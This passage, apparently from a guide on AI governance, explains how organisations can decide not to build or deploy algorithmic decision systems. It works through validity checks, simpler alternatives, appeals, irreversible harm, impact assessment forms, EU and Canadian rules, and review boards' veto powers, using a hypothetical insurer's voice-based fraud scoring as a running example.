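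Some tasks are conceptually impossible, because the data has no plausible connection to the thing predicted. Raji and colleagues' main example is inferring criminality from a photograph of someone's face. Other tasks are practically impossible, because the right data doesn't exist and never will. They include many predictive policing tools here, since nobody has accurate records of when and where crimes happen. A more powerful model can't recover information that nobody recorded, though it may fix a badly engineered system. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that arguments from impossibility can depend on disputed philosophical claims, so a reviewer who makes one should also look for evidence of actual failure.

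Coston and colleagues suggest that a team look for the gap between its aim and its data by writing down what it would ask an oracle that knew the future, then comparing that with the records. A child-welfare agency would ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Its records show whether someone called the hotline about the child again, or whether the agency removed the child from home. But neighbours may report a family where nothing is wrong, or miss one where a child is being harmed or neglected. The agency also sees removals only in the cases it chose to investigate.

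Coston and colleagues treat validity, meaning that a system measures what its designers think it measures, as a precondition for fairness. Equal error rates are of little use if the errors are about the wrong thing. From the social sciences they take several checks, four of which suit a reviewer:

- **Face validity.** Does the measure look as if it captures the thing? A measure that fails this check is invalid, but passing proves very little.
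- **Convergent validity.** Does it agree with an accepted measure? Agreement is weak evidence if the accepted measure has the same faults.
- **Discriminant validity.** Can it separate the thing from its neighbours? Researchers long struggled to show that tests of social intelligence measured anything apart from mental alertness.
- **Predictive validity.** Does it match related events later on? The Allegheny tool's developers showed that children with high scores were also more likely to end up in hospital with injuries.

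The insurer's oracle question is whether a claim is false, but its records show only which claims its investigators rejected. They investigated only claims that had already aroused suspicion, so nobody knows how many of the others were false. If claims handlers were quicker to suspect people with certain accents, a model trained on those records would reproduce that bias.

The supplier has tested its software on volunteers whom it paid to tell lies in a studio. The results are weak evidence of how the software would perform on claimants, who may sound strained because their house has flooded, they stammer, or they are speaking a second language. The supplier has no evidence that its software can distinguish these causes of strain from lying, so the proposal fails on discriminant validity even if the software is equally accurate across accents.

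A useful test would have investigators examine a random sample of real claims without seeing the scores, then check whether low scores identified the false claims. Someone other than the supplier should run it. Epic, a large American health-software company, said its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wang and colleagues recount that hundreds of hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

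The project should end if the inputs have no plausible link to the target, or if there is no record of the target to test the system against. If the link is plausible but untested, the reviewers should reject the project for now and state which test would reopen the case.

### Would something simpler do?

*To AI or Not to AI* (2025), a guide for public agencies from CDT, an American technology-policy group, starts with the agency's problems. The agency lists possible solutions and checks whether AI is viable before comparing it with the alternatives. The check covers evidence, data quality, the organisation's readiness and the risks, according to Digital Government Hub (2025). A team that starts with a supplier's product has skipped the list, and reviewers should send the team back to write one.

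The alternative to a proposed system may be a simpler model. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had 137 pieces of information about each defendant, yet researchers nearly matched its accuracy with a simple formula that used two. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, found that complex models did only slightly better than simple ones and kept the simple ones because people could interpret them.

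Sometimes a solution that requires no prediction is better than a predictive system. Judges use risk scores partly to identify defendants who might miss their court date, but sending defendants a reminder reduces missed dates. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues more generally that developers should design and evaluate predictive systems as interventions, because focusing on isolated prediction tasks hides the effects of the resulting decisions.

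Wang and colleagues use a proposal by Kleinberg and colleagues on hip and knee replacements to show that predicting an outcome can be very different from deciding how to intervene. The proposal was to predict which elderly patients would die within a year of surgery and give their operations to others. Replacing the riskiest tenth of patients would have avoided 10,512 futile operations but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived past the year. The model also predicted only death, while a surgeon would want to know how much each patient would gain from a new joint.

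Simple categories are also easier for people to understand and challenge. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority by age, occupation and medical condition, so people could see roughly when their turn would come and argue about whether the order was right. With a personal risk score, they would have had to wait for a message to learn their turn. However, well-organised groups can lobby their way into a priority category. Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery when there are more qualified people than places and nobody can predict who will do best, though they wouldn't use one for bail.

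Reviewers should base their decision on how the proposed system, the existing process and at least one simpler option perform on the same cases. If the simpler option does about as well, they should reject the more intrusive system.

The insurer already has a simpler method. Its staff investigate any claim that is made within 60 days of buying the policy or has receipts that don't match. They investigate 1,000 claims a year under these rules, and 180 turn out to be false. Suppose, generously, that the voice software catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones.

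| | False claims caught | Honest claimants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 180 | 820 |
| Voice software alone | 210 | 1,940 |
| Both together | 264 | 2,596 |

If the software replaced the rules, it would catch 30 more false claims and flag 1,120 more honest people. Using both together would be more efficient, provided that their mistakes are unrelated, but would still flag about 21 more honest people for each extra false claim caught. The reviewers don't think this improvement is enough, and nobody has confirmed the figures behind it.

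### Can people understand, contest or avoid it?

The insurer's draft letter tells flagged claimants that their claim "requires further checks". It doesn't mention the voice score, so an honest claimant wouldn't know what to dispute.

A written appeals procedure is weak evidence that appeals work. Idaho used a formula to set the level of assistance for people with developmental disabilities. When some of them suddenly lost much of their support, the state said that the formula was a trade secret. A court eventually ordered the state to disclose it. The state had thrown away two-thirds of its records because of errors and built the formula from the rest. Appeals had not exposed this. Raji and colleagues report that the officials who heard the appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

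Reviewers can rehearse an appeal by giving a colleague a wrong decision and only the information a real claimant would get. They then see whether the colleague can get the decision reversed, and how long that takes. The project should end if people couldn't discover a wrong decision, or if nobody they could reach had the power to change it. An unsubscribe link would be enough for the travel agency's advertisements.

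Appeals also belong in the budget. Wang and colleagues thought none of the eight systems they examined offered a satisfactory way to contest a decision. If half of the insurer's 1,940 wrongly flagged claimants appealed, and each appeal took three hours, staff would spend 2,910 hours a year on appeals, time the supplier had left out of its sales presentation.

Explaining how a system works can make it easier to cheat. If the insurer reveals that long pauses lower the score, fraudsters will practise speaking without them. COMPAS has a similar weakness, since defendants answering its questionnaire say whether they agree that "A hungry person has a right to steal", and most can guess which answer is safer. Checking receipts still works after everyone knows about it, but a system that works only while people don't know how it works cannot pass this test.

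Whether people can avoid the system is easier to judge. The insurer could let them claim in writing, without delaying the claim or holding the choice against them. The proposal includes none of these protections, so it fails this test.

### Can anyone undo the harm?

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system for more than two years before it realised that over 90% of its accusations were false, according to Kawakami and colleagues. Raji and colleagues describe one of the accused, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy. When the state cleared him two years later, an apology and a refund could not reverse the bankruptcy.

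Reviewers need a timeline showing how soon the firm would notice a mistake, how soon it could correct it, and what would have happened to the person affected by then. They should also ask whether the firm could return to the old process. If it has dismissed the staff who ran that process, it may not be able to switch off the new system in practice.

A voice system did serious damage in Britain even though its task, deciding whether two recordings had the same speaker, was clearer than judging honesty and had a checkable answer. In 2015 Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran English exams for international students, used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to sit the test. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results and got no expert opinion before it began cancelling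 the visas of people with invalid tests. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, though only some of them did so by disproving the accusation. Raji and colleagues criticize the decision to put so much more effort into finding cheats than into protecting people the system wrongly accused.

A project should end if an error would cause severe, irreversible harm before anyone could catch it. If reviewers applied this test to every possible harm, hospitals couldn't use anything, so reviewers should compare the system's risk with the risk of the current process.

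The insurer could compensate for a late payment by adding interest, and it could pay for emergency accommodation during an investigation. The shared database is worse because a correction may never reach every other insurer that saw a name there and refused cover. The proposal fails as designed, but the insurer could fix this by keeping scores to itself.

### Weighing and minimum requirements

A firm could score each answer out of five and average the scores. A hypothetical proposal that scores 1 for entitlement, 5 for benefit, 5 for accuracy, 4 for privacy and 5 for cost would average 4.0 and pass a threshold of 3.5. If the firm also requires at least 3 for entitlement, the same proposal fails.

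Averaging the results of these tests assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for cost and benefit, since a firm may well pay more for a product that helps people more, but it makes no sense for a test of who has the right to decide, because being accurate doesn't give anyone that right.

Giving entitlement enough weight to block this proposal would let other weak ones pass. To bring this proposal below 3.5, entitlement would have to count for more than a third of the total. But even at one third, a mediocre system that scored 5 for entitlement and 3 for everything else would rise from 3.4 to about 3.7 and pass.

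Minimum requirements also have drawbacks. A reviewer who wants a project approved can raise a score from 2 to 3, and a firm that sets strict minimums for every criterion will reject nearly every project. It's better to set only a few and write them as factual statements. "The customer has legal authority to make this decision" is harder to manipulate than a score of 3 for entitlement. The strongest candidates are an acceptable purpose, a right to the power the system gives, a target that someone can measure, and a working way to correct serious errors. Reviewers can weigh the other criteria.

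Reviewers will still disagree. Kawakami and colleagues originally required discussions to end in consensus, but dropped the rule after participants called it impractical and unnecessary. Their report template includes a recommendation, the reasons for it, any follow-up work, and the main counter-arguments with a reply to each. A firm could adopt the template unchanged, but would have to add its own minimum requirements because the guidebook is meant to prompt discussion and lets the agency set the threshold. Nobody had used the guidebook in practice when it was published, so there is no evidence that its questions lead to better decisions.

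### What would change the insurer's answer

The honesty score gets a no-go. Adding a consent box wouldn't change that, because claimants can't realistically decline. Neither would adding a human investigator who sees the score and little else, or reporting new error rates broken down by accent.

These facts would matter:

| Test | What the insurer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Right to the power | The law or the regulator specifically allows voice analysis in claims, with limits that claimants could reasonably accept |
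| Measurement | In an independent trial on random claims, low scores pick out false claims and don't merely pick out distress, illness or accent |
| Simpler methods | The software finds enough false claims that the existing rules miss to justify the extra investigations |
| Contesting and avoiding | Claimants know about the score, can claim in writing without penalty, and can reach someone with power to overrule it |
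| Undoing harm | Urgent payments continue during an investigation, and no score leaves the company |

If all five held, the reviewers could approve a limited trial. In that trial, a low score might prompt a closer look at the documents but could never justify rejecting a claim. The reviewers would also name the result that would end the trial.

Meeting the third row without the second would take luck, so the measurement trial should come first. If the trial fails, none of the other work is worth doing.

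The team could move faster by changing the target. Software could transcribe the call and flag where the claimant's account contradicts the receipts or the policy date. Staff could check each contradiction against the recording, and the claimant could respond. This proposal would still need testing because transcription errors could create false contradictions, but it stays close to what the insurer may already do and could get conditional approval in months.

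### What refusal costs

Refusing a system can also hurt people, and the tests above make this easy to overlook because they examine the new system but not the existing process. Human decisions are often slow, expensive, inconsistent and prejudiced, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Few of the insurer's claims handlers could pass a test of discriminant validity, and they may already be delaying payments to people whose accents they distrust, without any record of it.

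Ordinary people seem to care about the harm of not building a system. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked 295 Americans to think up uses for AI and pick the one that AI would change most. The participants then described the harms and benefits of developing it, and of not developing it, and said whether it should go ahead. Of these participants, 83% said yes. The amount of harm they expected from not developing it predicted their answers better than any harm or benefit they expected from developing it. They worried that not developing it would mean wasted time, inefficiency and lost access to help.

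The 83% figure doesn't justify approving the voice software. Participants were judging uses they had thought of themselves, many of them for help with daily life, and nobody asked them about a system that an insurer would use on them. Some of their answers also reflected a general attitude to AI. Among those who rejected their chosen use, 55% had already said that present-day generative AI shouldn't exist, compared with 14% of all participants. About one in six saw no harm in going without the use they had picked. Still, a review form that covers only the harms of building a system leaves out the consideration that best predicted participants' judgments.

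A bad existing process is a reason to change something, but the proposed system may not be the right change. The insurer could instead stop its handlers acting on hunches and require a written reason for each investigation. Reviewers should compare the system with that improved process as well as with the present one. Software can also make things worse by misjudging the same voice on every call, whereas a claimant who meets one suspicious handler may get a fairer one next time.

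A company can sometimes calculate the cost of refusing a system and find that it is small. Suppose that the insurer has 200,000 customers and loses £3,000 on average to each false claim. Adding the voice software to the existing rules would catch 84 more false claims and save £252,000 a year, or £1.26 per customer, before paying for the software, the investigators or the appeals. It would also put 1,776 more honest people under suspicion, so refusing the software is easy to defend.

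Rejecting a flawed system can sometimes leave people worse off. Imagine a clinic that answers patients' messages in the order they arrive, so that one about chest pain can wait behind 40 requests for repeat prescriptions. A model that moves urgent-looking messages to the top might be hard to explain, and it would miss some emergencies. But staff would still read every message, and the clinic could limit how long any message waits. Rejecting the model because its ranking is hard to explain would leave the patient with chest pain behind those 40 requests. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if no available alternative, including shutting it down, would fix its flaws without causing other serious harm.

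A refusal should therefore state what will happen to the people the system was meant to help, and who will address their problem. The insurer, for example, might introduce a better receipt check by spring. If the reviewers have no answer, they should reconsider whether conditions could make the proposal acceptable. They should still refuse a system that can't measure its target, because approving it would leave the old problem in place and add a new one.

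## Impact assessments and the rules that require them

The insurer's reviewers needed the voice software's purpose, its test results, the existing fraud rules and the draft letter to claimants before they could refuse it. An impact assessment puts this material in one document. To make the assessment useful, the team also compares the system with other ways of solving the problem, and states what it would do about each likely harm and how much harm would remain. The document should end with a decision and the reasons for it, but it is easy to design a form that leaves these out.

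### Microsoft's template, field by field

Microsoft (2022) published the impact assessment form it wrote for its own teams. The company has since revised the internal rules behind the form, so the current form may differ.

| Part of the form | What the team enters | Where a no-go could appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Profile and dates | Authors, reviewers, and planned dates for each stage from planning to retirement | Nowhere: "retired" is a stage, but "rejected" isn't |
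| 1.3–1.8 Description | Purpose, features, countries, type of deployment, intended uses | A reviewer could object to the purpose, but has no field for it |
| 2.1 Fitness for purpose | How the system will solve the problem | Weak evidence here is a ground for refusal |
| 2.2–2.3 Stakeholders | Benefits and harms for each group, who oversees the system, who makes decisions with it and about whom | Nowhere |
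| 2.4 Fairness | Groups that might get worse service, fewer opportunities or demeaning portrayals | Nowhere |
| 2.5–2.8 Tick boxes | Maturity of the technology, difficulty of the task, role of humans, complexity of the setting | Nowhere |
| 3.1 Restricted Uses | Uses that the law or company policy limits | The restriction may itself forbid the use |
| 3.2–3.5 Limits | Unsupported uses, known limitations, failures, misuse | Nowhere |
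| 3.6 Sensitive Uses | Yes or no to each of Microsoft's triggers | A "yes" sends the case to a separate review |
| 4.1–4.2 Data | What data the system needs and what already exists | Nowhere |
| 5.1 Harms | Each harm, the company rule that covers it, and ideas for mitigation | Nowhere |
| 5.2 Rules | Which of the company's rules apply | Nowhere |
| 5.3 Sign-off | Reviewer's name, date and comments | A reviewer can withhold approval or object in the comments |

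Field 2.1 of the form provides the best grounds for refusing a project. In its guide to the form, Microsoft (2022) tells teams to explain how people solve the problem now, why the system would be better than other approaches, what evidence will show this, and what the system's output represents. One example of a poor fit is software that treats smiles as emotions, because a smile, unlike an emotion, is not an internal state. Reviewers could use these answers to apply the tests for measurement and simpler alternatives.

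The rest of the form steers teams towards fixing the system. Teams enter release dates before they consider any harm. One fairness rule covers only differences in service that the team can remedy by building the system differently. The table in field 5.1 has a space for a mitigation beside each harm, but nowhere to record that a harm has no acceptable remedy. According to the guide, teams should discuss any harms that remain and develop mitigations for those too.

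The sign-off gives reviewers some power because the team must secure all required approvals before it starts development. But reviewers confirm only that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team", which could be true even if the system should not be built.

Microsoft's guide uses the example of an imaginary AI system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The team realises that poorer patients may have gone home early in the past for financial reasons, so the model might predict short stays for them and affect their access to a bed. The team plans to compare how well the system performs for these patients and for others, and to reconsider the design if it finds a disparity. That is sensible, but a legitimacy review would also consider whether predicted length of stay should affect who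 gets a bed, and whether a nurse's daily estimate would work as well. The team also foresees that health insurers could use the predictions to deny payment for longer stays. It classes this as an "unsupported use", which warns customers against it but doesn't prevent it.

The form is part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, v2, which does list discontinuing a system as an option when the evidence doesn't support an intended use. The team can instead close the gap, or withdraw that use and tell customers. Other rules in the standard are less strict. If a system misses its release criteria for human oversight, the team and its reviewers must write a plan for managing the gap until they can close it.

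Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a separate form, is meant to help teams produce "backlog items", which are tasks for the system's developers. Such tasks are useful once someone has decided to build the system. Coston and colleagues describe checklists as "deploy by default", and that description fits these forms too.

### Adding the decision

A firm can keep a form like Microsoft's and add a page that records:

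- the decision, whether go, conditional approval, deferral or no-go;
- the harm that would remain after every planned mitigation, and whether it is acceptable;
- the best alternative that doesn't involve the system;
- what evidence would change the decision;
- who decided, and which reviewers disagreed.

The insurer's voice software shows why the remaining harm needs its own column. The claims team could easily fill in the first two columns below.

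| Harm | Team's mitigation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants wait for their money | Hire more investigators | The software still puts 1,940 honest people a year under suspicion |
| The software may misjudge some accents | Compare error rates between groups | Nobody has shown that low scores indicate lying |
| Other insurers see the names of people wrongly flagged | Send corrections to the shared database | An insurer that has already refused someone cover may never see the correction |

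With only two columns, the assessment looks complete and responsible. The third column contains the reasons for the no-go.

### Voluntary standards

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. In the map function, a firm establishes what a system is for, who it will affect, and its likely benefits, costs and harms. According to *AI RMF Core* (2023), the firm should then know enough to make an initial go or no-go decision about designing, developing or deploying the system.

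Under item 1.1 of NIST's manage function, the firm again determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST's *Manage*, a page of advice on this function, warns that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem. Its reading list for this item includes the 2020 Barcelona session on when not to build. A firm can mitigate, transfer, accept or avoid a serious risk, and it could avoid one by dropping the system. NIST also tells firms to consider viable alternatives without AI.

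NIST gives less help with making the decision. Its suggested actions for item 1.1 include tracking risks and evaluating trade-offs, but it names no result that should lead to a no-go. None of the three questions it suggests for the firm's records covers whether the firm decided to proceed, or why. In the framework itself, NIST (2023) makes everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool, but elsewhere it gives executives responsibility for decisions about risk. A firm that adopts the framework must therefore set its own threshold for refusal and name the person who applies it. NIST is revising the framework, so these provisions may change.

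The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that the firm has processes for governing AI, but the standard doesn't specify what any particular product must do (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026, *Engaged AI Governance*). A firm could hold the certificate without ever having refused an AI system. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on assessing the impact of individual systems.

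### What European law bans

For a few purposes, the European Union has already made the decision. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned the following practices, with some conditions and exceptions:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
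- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education;
- using biometric data to infer sensitive facts such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places.

Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026 under an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

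The amendment text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets different rules for purpose-built and general tools. A company may not sell an app intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, even if the app has safeguards. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the rule only if the product lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A firm's own reviewers should also distinguish a harmful purpose from a harmful side effect.

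Most doubtful proposals won't fall under any of these bans. For example, if the home insurer operated in the EU, the ban on inferring emotions wouldn't stop it from scoring claimants' voices, because that ban covers only workplaces and education.

### Fundamental rights assessments

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on "deployers", the organisations that use a system, and not on the companies that develop and sell it. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists three groups:

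- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services, which the European Commission's *Recital 96* links to areas such as education, health care, social services, housing and justice;
- organisations that use AI for credit scoring, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

Systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

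This leaves out many private firms. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, but an ordinary company that uses it to rank job applicants doesn't have to carry out an Article 27 assessment. Neither does the company that sold it the software. The home insurer wouldn't have to do one either, because the insurance category covers only life and health policies.

Under Article 27, deployers must describe how they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, and who it is likely to affect. They must also set out the specific risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. Article 27 doesn't require them to justify using the system, compare it with an alternative or record a decision to proceed. They must then send the results to a national regulator, but the article doesn't require them to wait for its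 approval.

In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. This saves work, but a hospital's assessment of a product could then come largely from the company selling it.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the date Article 27 starts to apply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also lets deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments, and requires the EU's AI Office to include this option in the questionnaire it must develop for them.

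Systems already on the market or in use by the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to assess it under Article 27. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Because the duty has not yet begun, there is no record of compulsory assessments to show whether they stop projects.

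### Data protection assessments

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to private firms in every industry. Article 35 requires them to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in ways likely to create a high risk for people. One example is automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

In a data protection assessment, the firm must describe the risks and safeguards and assess whether its use of the data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The test of necessity and proportionality is closer to a legitimacy review than anything in Article 27. The insurer, for instance, would have to explain why it needs to analyse claimants' voices when it could check their receipts. In other respects the data protection assessment is narrower because, according to the law firm Freshfields,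 it concentrates on risks to personal data, whereas an Article 27 assessment also covers rights such as freedom of expression and access to justice.

If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the firm to consult the data protection authority before it starts. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases. It can also ban the use of the data, which allows it to stop a system before anyone is subjected to it.

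However, the firm's own assessment determines whether that body hears about the case. If the insurer's team concluded that training its investigators reduced the remaining risk from high to medium, it would have no duty to consult and could launch at once. If it admitted that the risk was still high, it might wait for months and receive a ban. A team with a launch date therefore has a reason to judge its own safeguards sufficient.

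The number of consultations is a poor measure of how well the rule works. A low number could mean that firms fix or drop their riskiest projects before they have to consult the regulator, or that they understate the risks. To find out which, someone would have to read the assessments that never led to a consultation.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. According to the AI Council Toolkit's *Impact Assessments*, the assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more thorough outside review and a human making the final decision. At the highest level, the department needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

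Unlike Microsoft's form, the questionnaire uses a score to determine who must approve the system, and a high enough score takes the final decision away from the department that wants it. But no score leads to automatic refusal, and a department can reduce a system's risk score by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points. A system with 80% of the maximum risk score would drop to 68%, which moves it from the highest level to the next one down, where it no longer needs the ministers' approval.

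The discount for mitigation is reasonable when safeguards make a system less dangerous, but it makes less sense when people object to the system's purpose, because a department can earn points for consultation and data quality without changing that purpose. A firm that copies the Canadian method should use the score before mitigation to determine who makes the decision.

### How an assessment fails

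Suppose the insurer signs a contract for the voice software in March and trains its staff in May. In June, someone notices that the launch checklist requires an impact assessment. The claims manager who chose the software writes the assessment over a weekend.

The manager probably won't report that checking receipts would have been better. The assessment lists a mitigation for each harm. The legal department finds that no ban applies and that Article 27 doesn't cover home insurance. Because the manager rates the remaining risk as medium, nobody consults the data protection authority. The project manager confirms that the form is complete, and the software goes live in July. The documents are all in place, but nobody who could stop the project has considered whether it should exist.

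The assessment came too late, its author had a stake in the project, and the form had no option except mitigation. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. If the manager had filled out the same form in January, there would still have been nowhere to record a refusal.

Outside reviews have similar limits. Microsoft commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to examine products it was already licensing to American police and other law enforcement agencies. The resulting report, *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023), avoided the problem of a project team assessing its own work, but it came after the sales. According to Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, the assessors set out to identify actual and potential harms to human rights, judge how closely Microsoft was involved in them,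 and recommend ways to mitigate or remedy them. Assessors with that brief could recommend ending a contract, but they wouldn't have to say whether the company should have sold the product.

### What writing an assessment can change

Defenders of impact assessments can reply that refusals are the wrong measure of whether assessments work. Even at a firm that never refuses a project, a team that has to list the people its system affects may discover a problem and change the design.

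Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos provide some evidence for a version of this argument. They studied a start-up that makes training and support software for industry, with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer. The researchers drew 14 requirements from the AI Act, on subjects such as risk management and human oversight, and held a workshop where the development team compared them with its current practices. Team members then suggested ways to meet the requirements and ranked them by impact and effort. The researchers tracked what the company did about three of the requirements.

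The team found that some requirements matched what it already wanted for the product and that its existing work satisfied others. It prioritized requirements that helped users or its own developers, but saw verification requirements as box-ticking. This suggests that paperwork is more likely to influence a design when developers can see who benefits from it. If a decision page is added to a form, the project team may treat that as box-ticking too, so someone outside the team should fill it in.

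The study is weak evidence about impact assessments in general. It covers one small company, whose own governance officer helped run the research, and none of the company's products was high-risk under the Act. The workshop dealt with how to meet legal requirements for software the company was already making, so it couldn't show whether an assessment would have stopped a product. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos also report that researchers have rarely tested governance tools in real development teams. The claim that assessments improve designs is plausible but needs better evidence.

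The value of a design change also depends on whether the purpose is acceptable and the system can do its job. If an assessment finds that the clinic's model for sorting patients' messages misses emergencies described in poor English, fixing this could save a life. No such change would justify using the insurer's voice software, because nobody has shown that its scores can detect a false claim.

A firm can test whether impact assessments improve its designs by saving each design as it stood before the assessment and comparing it with the released version. Some changes would have happened anyway, so the team should record which ones came from the assessment and what prompted them. If the only differences are in the documents, the assessment didn't improve the design.

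## Who decides, and with what power

Even a good impact assessment must go to someone with the authority to stop the project. A firm that sets up a review body has to decide in advance what a team must do if the body rejects its project, and who can overrule the rejection.

### Four degrees of power

Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2021), a guide written with the consulting firm Accenture, describes committee powers ranging from voluntary advice to halting a product launch. There are at least two levels of power in between.

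| Power | What the team must do after a no | Who answers if the project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Read it, and reply if the firm's rules require a reply | The manager who owns the product |
| Required sign-off | Wait, change the proposal and ask again | Whoever signs in the reviewer's place |
| Veto that executives can override | Stop, or appeal to a named executive | That executive |
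| Veto that executives cannot override | Drop the project or propose a different one | The directors, for breaking a contract or the law |

Advice is easy to provide, and teams may speak more freely to reviewers who can't block their projects. But the team that most needs the advice can ignore it. A firm can strengthen the advice slightly by requiring a written reply. At the home insurer, the claims director would have to explain why the company should use voice scores that nobody has shown to detect false claims, but could give an evasive answer and still launch.

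A required sign-off means the project can't proceed until a particular person signs. It works as a veto only if that person may refuse because the product is a bad idea, and the sign-off on Microsoft's form doesn't cover that question. The rules also need to name who may sign. Otherwise the team can wait until the sceptical reviewer is away and ask a deputy.

With an overridable veto, the project stops unless a named executive decides otherwise. That executive should sign a statement that repeats the reviewers' main finding and gives reasons for proceeding, with a copy to the board of directors. Few chief executives would want to sign a statement such as "We will delay honest customers' payments because of a score that nobody has validated." If a vice-president can override the reviewers with a phone call, their veto is effectively advice that delays the project.

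A veto that no executive can override is hard to create inside a firm. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, and management can disband the board. A separate organisation can bind the firm through a contract, though the firm could still break it and pay the penalty. In 2023 they knew of only one AI ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts, not on which products Meta builds. The law provides firmer vetoes. In the United States, a study that falls under an institutional review board, which protects people who take part in research, can't begin until the board approves it.

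Most firms should choose the third option and let only the chief executive or the directors override, because reviewers make mistakes. With an absolute veto, the firm would have no remedy if they refused the clinic's message-sorting model for a poor reason. Schuett and colleagues suggest making overrides harder by requiring as large a share of the directors' votes as the ethics board had for its decision. If the ethics board refused a project by four votes to one, eight of ten directors would have to vote to proceed. They propose this rule for outside boards, but a firm could also use it with an internal one.

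### Boards already at work

Little is known about how much power review bodies have, because firms rarely publish their rules. The most detailed evidence comes from *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024). Between July and September 2023, the researchers interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science. Eight worked in industry, and three each in universities, government and nonprofits. By field, five were in technology, four in health, three in finance and five in other areas. The researchers chose technical staff over executives because they wanted people who had taken part in reviews.

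Eight of the 17 had a review board for algorithms: all four people in health, both in finance, one in technology and one in government. Three of the health boards and both finance boards could make go or no-go decisions. Of those three health boards, one decided by majority vote, one by unanimous vote and one through its co-chairs. Both finance boards required consensus. The fourth health board and the technology and government boards had no decision-making power.

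Participants most often tied success to fitting the review into something the organisation already had (10 mentions). Support from leaders, receptive developers and an existing culture of regulation had six mentions each. Fitting into an existing process helps in finance because banks already review their statistical models as part of risk management, so an AI review can use a checkpoint that staff respect. But the review may also inherit the older process's purpose. A risk team that has spent 20 years checking whether models are accurate will probably keep focusing on accuracy.

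Thirteen participants cited the tension with profit as an obstacle, and six cited the difficulty of enforcing responsibility. Enforcement was harder where the board couldn't refuse a project.

These are opinions from a small group, some of whom the researchers met at a conference on fairness in computing. Nobody measured whether boards with these features made better decisions. Almost everyone who had a board struggled to define success, though some counted reviews and approvals. The study shows that some boards have formal power to refuse projects, especially in health and finance, but gives no figures for how often they use it.

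### Members, money and information

Northeastern University recommends mixing technical, legal and ethical experts with people who know the field, and sometimes members of the public. For the voice software, an engineer could assess the supplier's trial, a claims handler would know how people sound just after a kitchen fire, and someone from a debt-advice charity would know how a late payout affects a family.

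A firm could appoint one person instead. Four of Hadley's participants worked somewhere with a single responsible decision maker, and they valued the speed and clear responsibility. Participants also listed drawbacks, including too much work for one person, narrow knowledge, conflicts of interest and disruption when the person leaves. For a company of 30 people, one decision maker with an outside adviser may be the only realistic choice.

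The review body shouldn't report to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch. Schuett and colleagues favour a direct channel to the board of directors, ideally to its risk committee. They would let a member be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. Because internal reviewers have careers in the same company, somebody outside the business units they review should set their pay and write their appraisals.

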